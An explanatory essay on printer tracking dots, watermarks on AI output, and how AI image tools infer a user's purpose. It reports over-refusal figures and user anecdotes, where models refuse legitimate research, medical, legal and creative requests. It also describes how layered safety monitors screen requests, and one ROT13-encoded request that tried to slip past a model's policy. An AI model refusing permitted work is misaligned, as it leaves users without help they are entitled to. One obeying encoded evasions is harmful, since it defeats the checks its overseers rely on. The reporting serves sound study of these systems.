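EFF had already published the pattern from a real page, which its researchers printed at a FedEx Kinko's copy shop in San Francisco, before it could read the code. At that stage the researchers treated the top row as part of each number and thought the values might be encrypted. The guide's rules, together with the order of the date and time that EFF's Seth Schoen (2007), in *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, set out, make the page easy to decode:

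| Column | Dots at | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, first pair |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 05 | Serial number, second pair |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, third pair |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, fourth pair |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute |

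Machine number 21052857 therefore printed the page at 12.50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right. The dots contain no name. According to the legal website FindLaw, the police have to ask the manufacturer or dealer for the buyer's name, or check whether the buyer registered the machine. In this case the search would have led to a copy shop, and the police would still have had to find the customer.

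Schoen found such dots on almost all colour laser printers and copiers, though not on colour inkjets. Manufacturers use different codes, and some machines omit the date and time and print the same pattern on every page. An investigator who has the suspected printer can match that pattern without decoding it. EFF's researchers saw no dots on several models from Oki and Samsung, but EFF warned in 2017 that all recent colour laser printers probably print some tracking code, visible or not.

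### A voluntary arrangement

Central banks' fear of colour copiers led to the tracking dots as well as CDS. In January 1993 the G10 central banks formed a committee, Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2), to find ways to stop people from copying money. In July 1995 its chairman wrote to Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, in a letter that EFF later published. He described two technologies that would stop copiers from reproducing banknotes, neither of them yet installed. A third system, which traced a forged note to the copier that made it, was "already operational". According to the attached summary, the members of the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), who then made all the world's colour copiers, had "voluntarily developed" this tracing system.

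There is some doubt about how voluntary this was. *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on government documents, argues that the manufacturers volunteered to avoid compulsion. SSG-2's steering committee thought that governments might one day have to ban imports of copiers without adequate protection, but it raised this possibility when the tracing system was already running. JBMA was also resisting one of the two blocking technologies, which used microwaves to detect special fibres in banknote paper, and in 1998 the developers of a revised version still had to convince JBMA. The manufacturers could therefore evidently refuse some measures. Press reports from 2004 traced the idea to a request from the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. That is compatible with the official version, since a company can voluntarily agree to a request.

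Investigators decoded the marks with a program called BITMAP, which JBMA supplied on floppy disk. Rules that JBMA drafted in 1997, also obtained by EFF, allowed only a country's central bank or police headquarters to request the program and required its custodian to promise to keep the details confidential. JBMA wanted 500,000 yen (about $4,000 at the time) per country for the first upgrade and expected 22 countries to pay. The 1998 *Distribution list of the Tracing System* includes Morocco's royal gendarmerie, South Korea's national police and the central banks of Latvia and Mexico. BITMAP apparently identified only the manufacturer, which then looked up the machine. Some manufacturers may have been slow to do so, because the minutes of a June 1998 SSG-2 meeting, published by EFF, include a reminder to delegates to report any trouble getting information from them.

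In September 1997 an official at the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing wrote that JBMA was upgrading the Bitmap software and, separately, that nothing had changed in "the Add-Dot tracing system". The letter suggests that there may have been two systems, although *Tracking dots in printers* treats BITMAP and the yellow dots as one.

The public learned about the tracking dots in the autumn of 2004. Dutch police admitted to the online magazine Webwereld that they had traced printers through the chain of vendors, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) by EDRi, a European digital rights group. By then, Canon had received a German "Big Brother Award" for secretly adding a code to its customers' printouts. When EFF broke the DocuColor code a year later, the Secret Service acknowledged an arrangement with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and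 When You Made Your Print*. EFF asked ten federal agencies for their records, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released its own in December 2008.

### From banknotes to other documents

When the public first heard of the marks, Dutch police were using them to look for people who forged railway tickets, so their use had already spread beyond banknotes. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros.

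The official papers support part of this account. *Tracking dots in printers* quotes a 2003 document in which the Council of the European Union planned a BITMAP centre at Europol, with a database that would hold "personal data of companies and persons". In 2009 Europol described the service as providing information on "equipment being used by counterfeiters". Neither passage compares the numbers of requests, and the chapter on forged money in Europol's *Annual Report 2007* (2008) does not mention BITMAP or give any figures for tracing. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on one secondary history rather than official statistics.

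The kind of document also matters. Europol's report describes a June 2007 raid on a print shop in Bogotá, where police seized false euros and dollars and found materials for forging French visas. Using a system built for banknotes to trace a forged visa stretches its purpose only a little. Using it to trace the author of a political leaflet would be a much larger step, which EFF's 2005 papers present as a danger rather than something the police had done.

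Private individuals can use the dots too. In 2025, collectors of Pokémon cards examined supposed prototypes from the mid-1990s and found dots showing a print date of 2024.

### What the dots did in the Reality Winner case

The best-known story about tracking dots is also one of the least certain. In June 2017 the news site The Intercept published scans of a secret report by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The FBI had already traced the leak to Reality Winner, an NSA contractor. Robert Graham of the security company Errata Security (2017) enlarged the white space in the scans, found yellow dots and entered them into EFF's decoder. It returned the printer serial number 29535218 and the date 9 May 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Graham pointed out that the NSA logs its print jobs and could use the dots to identify who had printed the pages.

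The dots were on the pages and could have identified the print job, but that doesn't mean the FBI used them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the FBI's account begins with creases in the pages, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out of a secure area. Investigators then narrowed the search to six people, one of whom, Winner, had been in email contact with the news outlet. Graham Cluley's *How The Intercept might have helped unmask Reality Winner to the NSA* adds that these six had printed the report. Winner admitted taking it when an FBI agent interviewed her on 3 June, two days before The Intercept published the scans.

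Fortune (2018) notes that the FBI did not mention the dots in its court filings but adds that they "no doubt clinched the case". The second claim is a guess, and investigators did not need the dots because they had a log of print jobs, six names and the emails. They may still have read the dots, since The Intercept had shown the government a copy before publication, but the public record doesn't establish that they did.

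### The case for tracing and the loss of anonymity

Tracing leaves users free to act. If the system had only left a mark, Ripps could have edited and printed his photograph of a receipt and some cash, and a court could have decided afterwards whether the print broke the American rules on reproducing money. Tracing also needs no library of forbidden designs, so it works on forgeries that no detector would recognise.

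The dots give police a lead to the machine that printed a forged note, even if the note has passed through dozens of hands and the person caught with it may not know where it came from. They can also link notes found in different cities. SSG-2's summary stated that the system "considerably increases the likelihood" of catching counterfeiters, and JBMA's 1997 draft called counterfeiting by colour copier "effectively prevented". Neither document gave figures, and JBMA was about to charge for the software. Dots from a laser printer don't help against gangs that print notes on a press, as in Bogotá, where police seized 57 printing plates. They are most useful against the casual counterfeiters whom SSG-2 worried about.

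The Secret Service and Xerox also said that they limited their use of the marks. EFF quotes Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, as saying that the agency gained information from them only in criminal cases. Eric Zahren, a spokesman for the agency, called the marks "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting, according to the news site TribLive. Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox, told EFF that the company considered each request individually and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters.

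EFF replied in 2005 that no law held anyone to these promises. This is the weakest point in the argument that tracing leaves judgement to the courts. A court judges what a person did with a page only if a case comes before it, and a manufacturer could give the Secret Service a customer's name without involving a judge. Police may identify and intimidate a dissident without ever bringing a case. BITMAP also went to countries whose courts differed widely in how much they protected the author of a leaflet.

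EFF's more basic objection is that the dots threaten anonymity. Its lawyer Lee Tien compared today's pamphleteers with the Russian samizdat writers of the 1980s, who circulated banned texts by hand, and argued that such movements will always need anonymous paper. EFF says labour organisers and whistleblowers are also at risk. One reply is that the dots identify a machine and not an author. This gives some protection to a copy shop's customers but very little to people who print at home, and someone who sold a printer second-hand may be held responsible for pages the new owner printed.

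Secrecy made the loss of anonymity worse, because people could not take precautions against a mark they had never heard of. It also weakened the case for the dots, since a hidden mark can help catch a counterfeiter but cannot deter one. The central banks had a reason for secrecy, as SSG-2 feared that people might get round its banknote mark once they knew what it did, and the same worry applies to dots. But the secrecy extended to ordinary customers. According to Schoen, the Secret Service visited one person who had asked how to turn the tracking off. That experience prompted a campaign at the MIT Media Lab, and thousands of people complained to their printers' manufacturers.

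Governments could have kept the dots without keeping them secret. A law could require manufacturers to tell buyers about the marks and police to get a warrant before matching a serial number to a name. This would answer most of the complaint about oversight. It wouldn't satisfy Schoen, who wants the technology gone, because a page that police can trace with a warrant is still not anonymous.

### Marks on AI output

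Makers of AI tools now mark pictures, sound and text as well, but mainly to show that AI produced them, not to identify who asked for them. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe among others, attach a digitally signed record to a file. The record can list the tool that made a picture and the edits that followed. Software can use the signature to check whether anyone has changed the record since it was signed, but the signature does not prove that every statement in the record is true. The record names the creator only if the creator chooses to be named.

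SynthID, from Google DeepMind, puts a mark into the content itself. In a picture, it makes small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, it slightly shifts the model's choices among likely next words, which leaves a statistical pattern over a long enough passage. A positive result means a tool using SynthID probably produced the material, but it doesn't identify the user.

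Either kind of mark could lead to a person if the company kept the right records. A watermark can carry a number, and a company could give each account its own, much as Xerox gave each printer a serial number. A company that stores everything its service generates could also search its logs for a matching picture, even if the mark contained no number at all. Anyone who wants to know whether a marked picture is anonymous therefore has to ask what the company stores as well as what the mark contains. (Stored prompts raise privacy questions of their own.)

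The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark does not have to identify the user. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies. It isn't obvious whether this exemption applies when a landlord asks an assistant to remove a crack from a photograph of a wall, since the edit changes very few pixels but makes a damaged wall look sound. If the assistant does mark the picture, a court will have a reason to ask what the landlord changed, but the mark alone won't show that the edit was deceptive, because a repaired family photograph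 would carry the same one.

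## How a language-driven tool infers a user's purpose

Printer dots and watermarks help people investigate a page or picture after it is made. A tool that takes instructions in words can respond before it makes anything, because an instruction may contain evidence of why the user wants the result.

### Describing a result instead of performing steps

To bring out the colours of a sky in Photoshop by hand, a user selects the sky with the Magnetic Lasso and adjusts its hue and saturation, then its brightness and contrast. In *Narrowing the language gap*, the Adobe designer Archie Bagnall uses this example to distinguish the "language of tools" from the "language of intent". In the language of intent, the user asks the program to highlight the colours of the sky, and the program works out the steps. This requires some representation of the result the user wants, which the clone tool does not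 need.

The result a user asks for is different from the purpose it serves. Bagnall points out that intent has layers, so a person who asks to turn a chair into a barstool may be redesigning a restaurant. The instruction mentions the chair, but the user may not mention the restaurant. Decisions about refusal usually depend on these broader purposes, such as the landlord's plan to use the picture in court.

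Users often disclose more than they need to, because explaining their purpose gets them a better picture. A designer who says a poster is for a children's party will probably get brighter colours. When Adobe (2026) expanded its assistant in June, it advertised upgrades that "better understand a creator's intent", and meant this as a convenience. But what users disclose about their purpose can also give a tool grounds to decline a request.

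### What counts as evidence of purpose

Suppose a user uploads a snapshot of a neighbour, Martin Hale, and asks for a realistic photograph of him being arrested outside his house, without saying why. In a satirical version, the user adds that the picture is for a joke poster at the allotment society, where Hale has been fining people for weeds. In a deceptive version, the user adds that Hale's employer has to believe the picture is real.

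The wording shows what the picture should look like, but not where it will go once the user has saved it. The word "realistic" matters because a cartoon of Hale in handcuffs would fool nobody, but satirists like realism too. A name is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool may be unable to tell which Martin Hale the user means, or whether he is a private person.

A user's stated reason is the most direct evidence of purpose, but an admission of bad intent is stronger evidence than an innocent explanation. A statement favours one purpose to the extent that people with that purpose are likelier to make it. If half of all satirists mention satire and a quarter of deceivers falsely claim to be satirists, the claim only doubles the odds that the user is a satirist. If one deceiver in twenty admits the aim and one satirist in ten thousand writes something that reads like an admission,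 the admission multiplies the odds of deception by 500. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real, because hardly anyone falsely confesses to a fraud, whereas an innocent explanation is easy to make up. An innocent explanation also becomes less informative as more people learn that it works.

Uploaded material can change the meaning of an instruction. "Put him in handcuffs" is an ordinary request if the picture shows an actor on a film set, but a worrying one if it shows a man photographed through his kitchen window. The upload also supplies Hale's face, which an image generator would otherwise have to invent, but it doesn't show whether Hale agreed to any of this.

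Earlier messages may suggest a motive. If the user asked half an hour ago how to get a neighbour sacked, the bare request looks much worse. Some tools can draw on past conversations too. Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps context across sessions and gradually learns its user's preferences. But earlier messages can mislead, because people change the subject, let relatives use their computers and ask questions out of curiosity. A careful deceiver can also start a new conversation and leave out the motive.

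Account information mostly shows who is asking. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a system the company is building to predict whether a user is over or under 18, so that it can send younger users to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Age is weak evidence of why somebody wants a picture of Hale, because a user of any age may be joking or trying to ruin him. An account's history is more useful. Someone who asks on Monday for a picture of Hale under arrest, on Tuesday for one of him drunk at work and on Wednesday for one of him taking a bribe is probably trying to damage his reputation, although each request alone would be ambiguous.

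### One request through the checks

The companies that run these tools combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public document about an image generator and its safeguards, describes them in some detail. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6. The 2.5 card does not discuss a case like Hale's, so the outcomes below are inferred from its rules.

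Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. The model would very likely refuse the deceptive version, since the user openly asks for a fake that will harm someone. It might also refuse the bare version. According to the card, convincing deepfakes that show real people in sexual, political or "otherwise sensitive" scenes violate the company's usage policies, and its safety tests include "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". A false arrest fits that description well. Refusing the bare request on this ground would be a content-based restriction, even though a language model applies it, because the refusal depends on what the picture would show.

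If a content rule already applies to a request without a stated purpose, stating one helps the user only if that purpose qualifies for an exception. It isn't clear that satire would. The card puts religious satire in the same group of test categories as compromising depictions of real people, which suggests that calling a request satire isn't enough to exempt it.

The language model that conducts the conversation can also decline a request. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly and use them to work out what is safe. Such a model might ask what the bare picture is for, or offer the satirist an obvious cartoon. The user's answer to a question gives the model more evidence, but the user can make that answer up.

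If the request gets through, a separate monitoring model checks the text and any uploaded image before generation starts. OpenAI trained it to "reason about prompt intent and content policies". According to the card, the two are also analyzed together to catch malicious edits. In Hale's case, the system can consider the request for an arrest alongside the snapshot, while a filter that read only the text would miss the kitchen window in the snapshot.

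The monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which is useful when the generator adds something nobody asked for, such as blood. This check can't distinguish the three versions of Hale's arrest, because all three could produce the same man, the same two officers and the same front garden. Any difference between them lies in the conversation. OpenAI's video generator has more output to check, and its *Sora 2 System Card* lists video frames and audio transcripts among the material that its safety models examine.

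A user stopped by one of these checks may learn very little about why. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer using an earlier image model copied out an error message that listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual" but contained nothing about purpose. The programmer complained that ChatGPT always succeeded where the programming interface had refused. If so, the refusal depended partly on whether the request was made through ChatGPT or the programming interface.

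The last check is on the user's account. The Images 2.5 card says that automated systems and human reviewers look for biological misuse, and that OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. The card describes nothing similar for pictures of neighbours. Adobe has a broader right to disable accounts, so it could disable a Firefly user's account after a week of requests about Hale.

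### Training a model to reason about a policy

In older safety training, people or other models labelled answers as good or bad under a written policy. Developers trained the model on these labelled answers without giving it the policy, so it had to infer the rule from the examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a four-stage training method that teaches reasoning models the text of their safety rules. These models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

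1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives the model a set of prompts together with the relevant policy text. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer. A second model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on the prompts, the reasoning and the answers. The model now has to produce the relevant rules from memory.
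4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards good answers, which improves the use the trained model makes of its reasoning.

The third stage matters most. The examples still contain reasoning about the policy but no longer contain the policy itself, so the model learns both the rules and how to apply them to requests that nobody labelled in advance.

In one example OpenAI published, a user wrote a message in ROT13, a code that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. The user was asking for the best untraceable payment method for a pornographic website, so that the police couldn't find them. According to the model's reasoning, running such a site might be legal, but the wish to avoid the police suggested "something shady or illegal". The model also treated the code as an attempt to get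 round the policy, and it refused.

That judgement rests mostly on the remark about the police. Without that remark, the user would have been asking about payments for a business that is lawful in many countries. The remark is close to an admission, so it was reasonable to give it a lot of weight. But the reasoning shows only how the model inferred an intent from the words, and a site owner who was afraid of a corrupt local police force could have written the same sentence.

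OpenAI says that o1, one of the first models trained this way, resisted harmful requests better than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. Other researchers have since adapted the method. *STAR-1* (2025) criticized earlier studies for not supplying concrete policies for a model to consult, and wrote its own for eight categories of harm, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and how to respond. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger model reasons about the policies and a weaker one learns from the reasoning. A small model can therefore learn how a large model judges requests, presumably along with some of its mistakes.

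### A policy supplied at run time

Deliberative alignment stores the policy in the model, so changing the policy means more training. A classifier can instead read the policy each time it runs. The model gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, takes a written policy and some content, and returns a classification with its reasoning. The content can be one message or a whole chat. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum whose staff want to find posts about cheating. They can write and revise the rule themselves, whereas a traditional classifier would need thousands of labelled posts and retraining after every change.

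OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. It uses the tool to check generated images and video. In some launches this reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of the total computing power, so in some areas OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons directly from a policy.

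With a tool like this, the author of the policy decides much of what counts as a bad purpose. A satirical magazine could permit realistic pictures of private people if they are labelled, while a school could forbid any picture of a named pupil, whatever the reason. The two could run the same classifier on the same request and get opposite answers. If a policy is vague, the judgements will be vague too, however well the model reasons. OpenAI also writes policies for others to use, and its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set written as prompts.

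### Assistants on top of older applications

Adobe has added an interpreter of this kind to much older software. With Firefly AI Assistant, announced in April 2026, the user describes an outcome, and the assistant chooses and carries out the steps across Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator and other programs. The output stays in Adobe's ordinary file formats, so the user can keep editing it by hand. In June, Adobe extended its public tests of similar assistants to more individual applications, including Premiere and Illustrator. People can also use Adobe's tools within ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

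Suppose the landlord asks the assistant to make the bedroom wall look sound for the hearing. The assistant has received a reason and could decline. If it goes ahead, it may well use something like the healing brush, and the brush will work from positions and pixels just as it did when the landlord held the mouse. So the application now has an upper layer that can take account of purpose and a lower layer that can't. (The banknote detector is in the lower layer too, but it works by content.)

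Users can move between the layers, and a request made in one doesn't always reveal the purpose of an edit made in the other. In November, Adobe (2026) introduced Generative Restyle, a Photoshop feature that turns an edit made by prompt into adjustable sliders. Adobe's earlier announcement of the Firefly assistant gave the example of a slider that adds or removes trees around a product photographed in a forest. An estate agent could make a harmless request for a little more greenery behind a house, then drag a similar slider until the trees hide an electricity pylon. The tool could interpret the request, but the edit that hides the pylon is a change in a number.

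Adobe also previewed connections that will let other companies' AI agents operate Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects on the user's own computer. One of these agents could fetch a brief from Google Docs, do the work and post the result in Slack. It would have far more evidence of the user's purpose than Photoshop ever had, because a brief usually explains what a picture is for. But the agent's maker, not Adobe, would decide what to do with that evidence. If the user chose an agent built on an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, there might be no check on the user's purpose.

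Someone who knows how to use the brush therefore still has a tool beneath the assistant that is neutral, in the sense that it takes no account of the user's purpose. Someone who has only ever typed requests depends on the assistant's judgement, since the brush is little help without hours of practice. ChatGPT Images gives its users no such lower layer to fall back on. The software that turns a prompt into an image runs on OpenAI's computers, and the company runs checks both before and after the image is generated.

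The lower layer may also come to infer a user's purpose. Adobe Design's *You can't describe your way to great design* argues that prompting is slow, like giving feedback to someone who isn't in the room. It calls for a canvas on which AI watches the designer's movements and prepares the next three moves, with no typing. Software that could predict those moves would have some representation of what the designer was trying to make, so it could react to a suspicious series of brush strokes, though the torn photograph and the cracked wall show how little the strokes alone would reveal. Words typed earlier would reveal more, and Adobe says that a Firefly conversation and its context carry over into Photoshop. Adobe presents this as a way to continue without starting again, and does not suggest using it to restrict the brush.

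### A tool or a commission?

Someone who asks for a picture in words is doing what customers have long done with artists. People who take on such work can ask what it is for, though many never have. A hired painter can turn down a portrait because of its purpose. A print shop can read a leaflet before printing it, and photo laboratory staff could see the pictures they developed.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) considers whether a person who prompts an AI system is the author of the output, and it draws on disputes about commissioned work. In one, a non-profit organisation had conceived a sculpture and given an artist detailed suggestions. The courts held that the artist was an author and that the organisation's suggestions were only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In another, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps,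 and directed the work in specific detail. The man was the author because the printer had only transcribed what he wanted.

The Office found prompting to be more like ordering the sculpture. In a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan, it wrote that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". It found that they don't control how the system turns those ideas into a picture. Its example was a generated image of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system determined the cat's breed, size, pose and expression without instructions, and added a human hand that didn't belong.

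Some of those who advised the Office disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author. The Intellectual Property Owners Association observed that a person who asks for a picture of a city under water gets one. The Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains that the Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology" and accepts that people can own their creative changes to an AI-generated picture. The Office also says that whether a system assists a person or stands in for one depends on how somebody uses it, not on what kind of system it is. The Firefly assistant can therefore resemble the map printer when a user asks it to crop a picture to a square, and the sculptor when the same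 user asks for a new background.

Adobe has described the relationship in both ways. It told the Copyright Office that a user receives an output "based solely on the AI's interpretation" of the prompt. In Digital Camera World's *Photoshop 2026 is here, but its best features are actually hidden*, Stephen Nielson, who directs product management for Photoshop, said the program offers "a lot of tools" and no button marked "click here for art". Both statements can be true, since the first is about generating a picture from a prompt and the second is about the rest of Photoshop.

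The copyright cases are about who made the creative choices, so they don't imply that an AI tool may decline a job because it resembles an artist. The map printer made no creative choices but could presumably still have turned the job away after reading the maps. A print shop, a sculptor and an AI assistant all receive enough information to form a view of the job, while a brush doesn't, however much or little it contributes to the picture.

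This comparison suggests that purpose-blind tools were a temporary phase. People once had to go through someone who could refuse, then software let them work alone, and now they go through an intermediary again. This account is partly right. *You can't describe your way to great design* notes that cheap digital cameras made hiring a photographer for routine headshots optional. A company that photographed its own staff no longer had to explain its purpose to anyone.

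But purpose-blind tools are much older than software. A pencil has no information about what it is drawing, and a skilled forger with a pen never needed anybody's permission. Software made this independence more common, but not universal. Fstoppers' *Adobe Introduces AI Assistant for Express and Photoshop* notes that people who weren't willing to learn Photoshop had to give all or part of the work to somebody else. They had no interlude of working independently, and went straight from hiring a person to instructing a machine. The idea of an interlude best fits people who learned to do the work themselves and now prefer to describe it, though they can still edit by hand.

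An AI assistant also differs from older intermediaries such as print shops. If one print shop turns a customer away, another on the same street may have different scruples and accept the job, whereas an AI company can apply one policy to millions of people at once. A printer in Hale's town might also know him and could call to ask whether he minds being on the poster, while the assistant has only the user's word that he will find it funny.

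## Apparent and real intent: errors of inference and the turn to judging outputs

A user who says that Martin Hale will laugh at the poster may be lying. The assistant can respond only to apparent intent, but the harm depends on real intent, which is what the user plans to do with the picture. When the two differ, the assistant may refuse an innocent user whose request looks bad or help a dishonest one whose request looks harmless.

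Some errors come from misreading, as when an assistant takes a photographer's question about where to shoot as a threat. A better model would not make this mistake. Other errors would remain even if the assistant understood every word. Suppose a satirist and a deceiver upload the same snapshot of Hale and ask for the same realistic image of an arrest, and neither gives a reason. Any rule based only on the request has to treat them alike, just as a rule based only on brush strokes had to treat the torn photograph and the cracked wall alike. The maker can set a strict rule that refuses the satirist or a lenient one that helps the deceiver, but needs more evidence to avoid both errors.

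### When harm is rare

Even a good check makes many mistakes if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a check catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

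Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, about 4.5 per cent, are right, so a flagged user is very probably innocent. If the tool refuses everything it flags, it turns away 21 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. The check is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from 0.1 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change this. Even if the check caught all 100, only about 4.8 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reducing the share of harmless requests it flags from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help far more, since about half of all flags would then be correct. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about a third of the original check's flags would be correct, so software that is tolerable on one service could infuriate users on another.

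Whether 21 wrong refusals are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Refusing every flagged request makes sense if fulfilling one harmful request does more than 21 times the damage of one wrong refusal. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition. A fake picture of a neighbour might not, especially if someone could make a similar one in an hour with a free image editor.

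### How often tools refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the tool's own policy, properly applied, would allow. Researchers usually test for it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Recent models rarely refuse the prompts in the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it screened refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the prompts in the XSTest set, counting only unanimous refusals. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, the rates ranged from 15.2 to 45.2 per cent.

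A request passes through several checks, so the conversational model isn't responsible for every refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set of prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. Improving the model's judgement could therefore remove only about a quarter of those refusals.

Refusals are also hard to count. A program that searched for stock phrases at the start of each answer counted refusals in 32.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers across the whole screening. The rate was 20.9 per cent when answers were judged by what they did, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational tone, which the program often missed, so its rate was 7.0 per cent by phrase count and 11.5 per cent by judgement.

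The results are worse in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused prompts written to be legitimate research requests in 845 of 4,226 trials (20 per cent) and complied only in part in a further 18 per cent. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9 per cent of the legitimate requests but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones, although a model responding to risk should refuse borderline requests more often.

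Some of these refusals may not strictly be over-refusals. If a company decides that its model should avoid most of virology, the model follows the policy correctly when it refuses a student's question, and the complaint should be about the policy. Benchmark writers use their own judgment of what is harmless, and a company may disagree.

For image generators, *OVERT* (2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts, in nine categories, that are likely to trigger refusals. It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts, so that a generator can't score well by drawing everything it is asked to. As with the text benchmarks, the prompts are meant to set off filters, so generators would refuse them more often than they refuse an ordinary user's prompts. They test for misreading but can't show how often a tool refuses somebody like the satirist, because invented prompts don't come from users with plans for the pictures.

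The opposite error, helping someone who lies about their intent, is harder still to measure. Nobody who gets a convincing fake by lying about its purpose will report the tool's mistake, whereas a novelist who is refused may complain. Benchmarks of harmful prompts don't measure this error well either, since most of their prompts are obviously harmful.

Small changes in wording can also change the result. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Two Claude models treated all versions alike for 87 to 89 per cent of the requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75 per cent. When a model answered one version and refused another, at least one of those decisions must have been wrong, because the purpose was the same.

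*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training examples. A typical example refusal starts with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained small open-weight models on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary ones, and varied which parts of the refusals they kept. A version of Meta's Llama trained on both the apology and the explanation answered only 39 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions. Trained on the explanation alone, it answered 71 per cent, or 80 per cent when the explanation named the specific act.

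The apology seems to teach a model to react to alarming words such as "blow up", whatever comes after them. Removing it made the same model slightly less safe, raising its compliance with one set of harmful requests from 2 to 6 per cent. These models are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, which may misread people for other reasons.

### Refusals as the user experiences them

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 people from the two groups. Users described refusals as misreadings of what they meant. When one man remarked that a single drink now tired him more than a couple did when he was young, the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer and reacted with "I certainly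 hope you don't!" when a safety message said that it could not break curses.

The professionals compared this with what they would do themselves. One considered a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine. She could see why a model would disengage, but in a clinic she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The patient's apparent intent would be to get high, but the real intent might be to keep a home by giving the drug to a landlord who would accept it instead of rent.

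The study is small, and only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support, so the interviews are better evidence of what a misreading is like than of how often it happens. The researchers also took the scenarios they asked people to rate from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. Even so, opinion was fairly balanced. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals gave the refusals an average of 4.07 and the users 3.64.

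Users of Adobe's AI Assistant report similar problems in *AI assistant user guidelines make it unusable in my work* (2024), a thread on Adobe's forum. A writer of horror comics complains that the assistant would not outline violent scripts. A lawyer who asked about a brief in a criminal case was told that the document, the question or the response had broken the user guidelines. A customer in manufacturing could not use the word "die", which in that trade is a tool for cutting or shaping material.

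These are anecdotes, and Adobe may have changed the assistant since. The refusals also look more like the result of content rules than of judgements about intent, though the lawyer planned to ask for a refund either way. The brief was full of guns and violence because the case was, and it's hard to believe that any system classified the lawyer's purpose as sinister.

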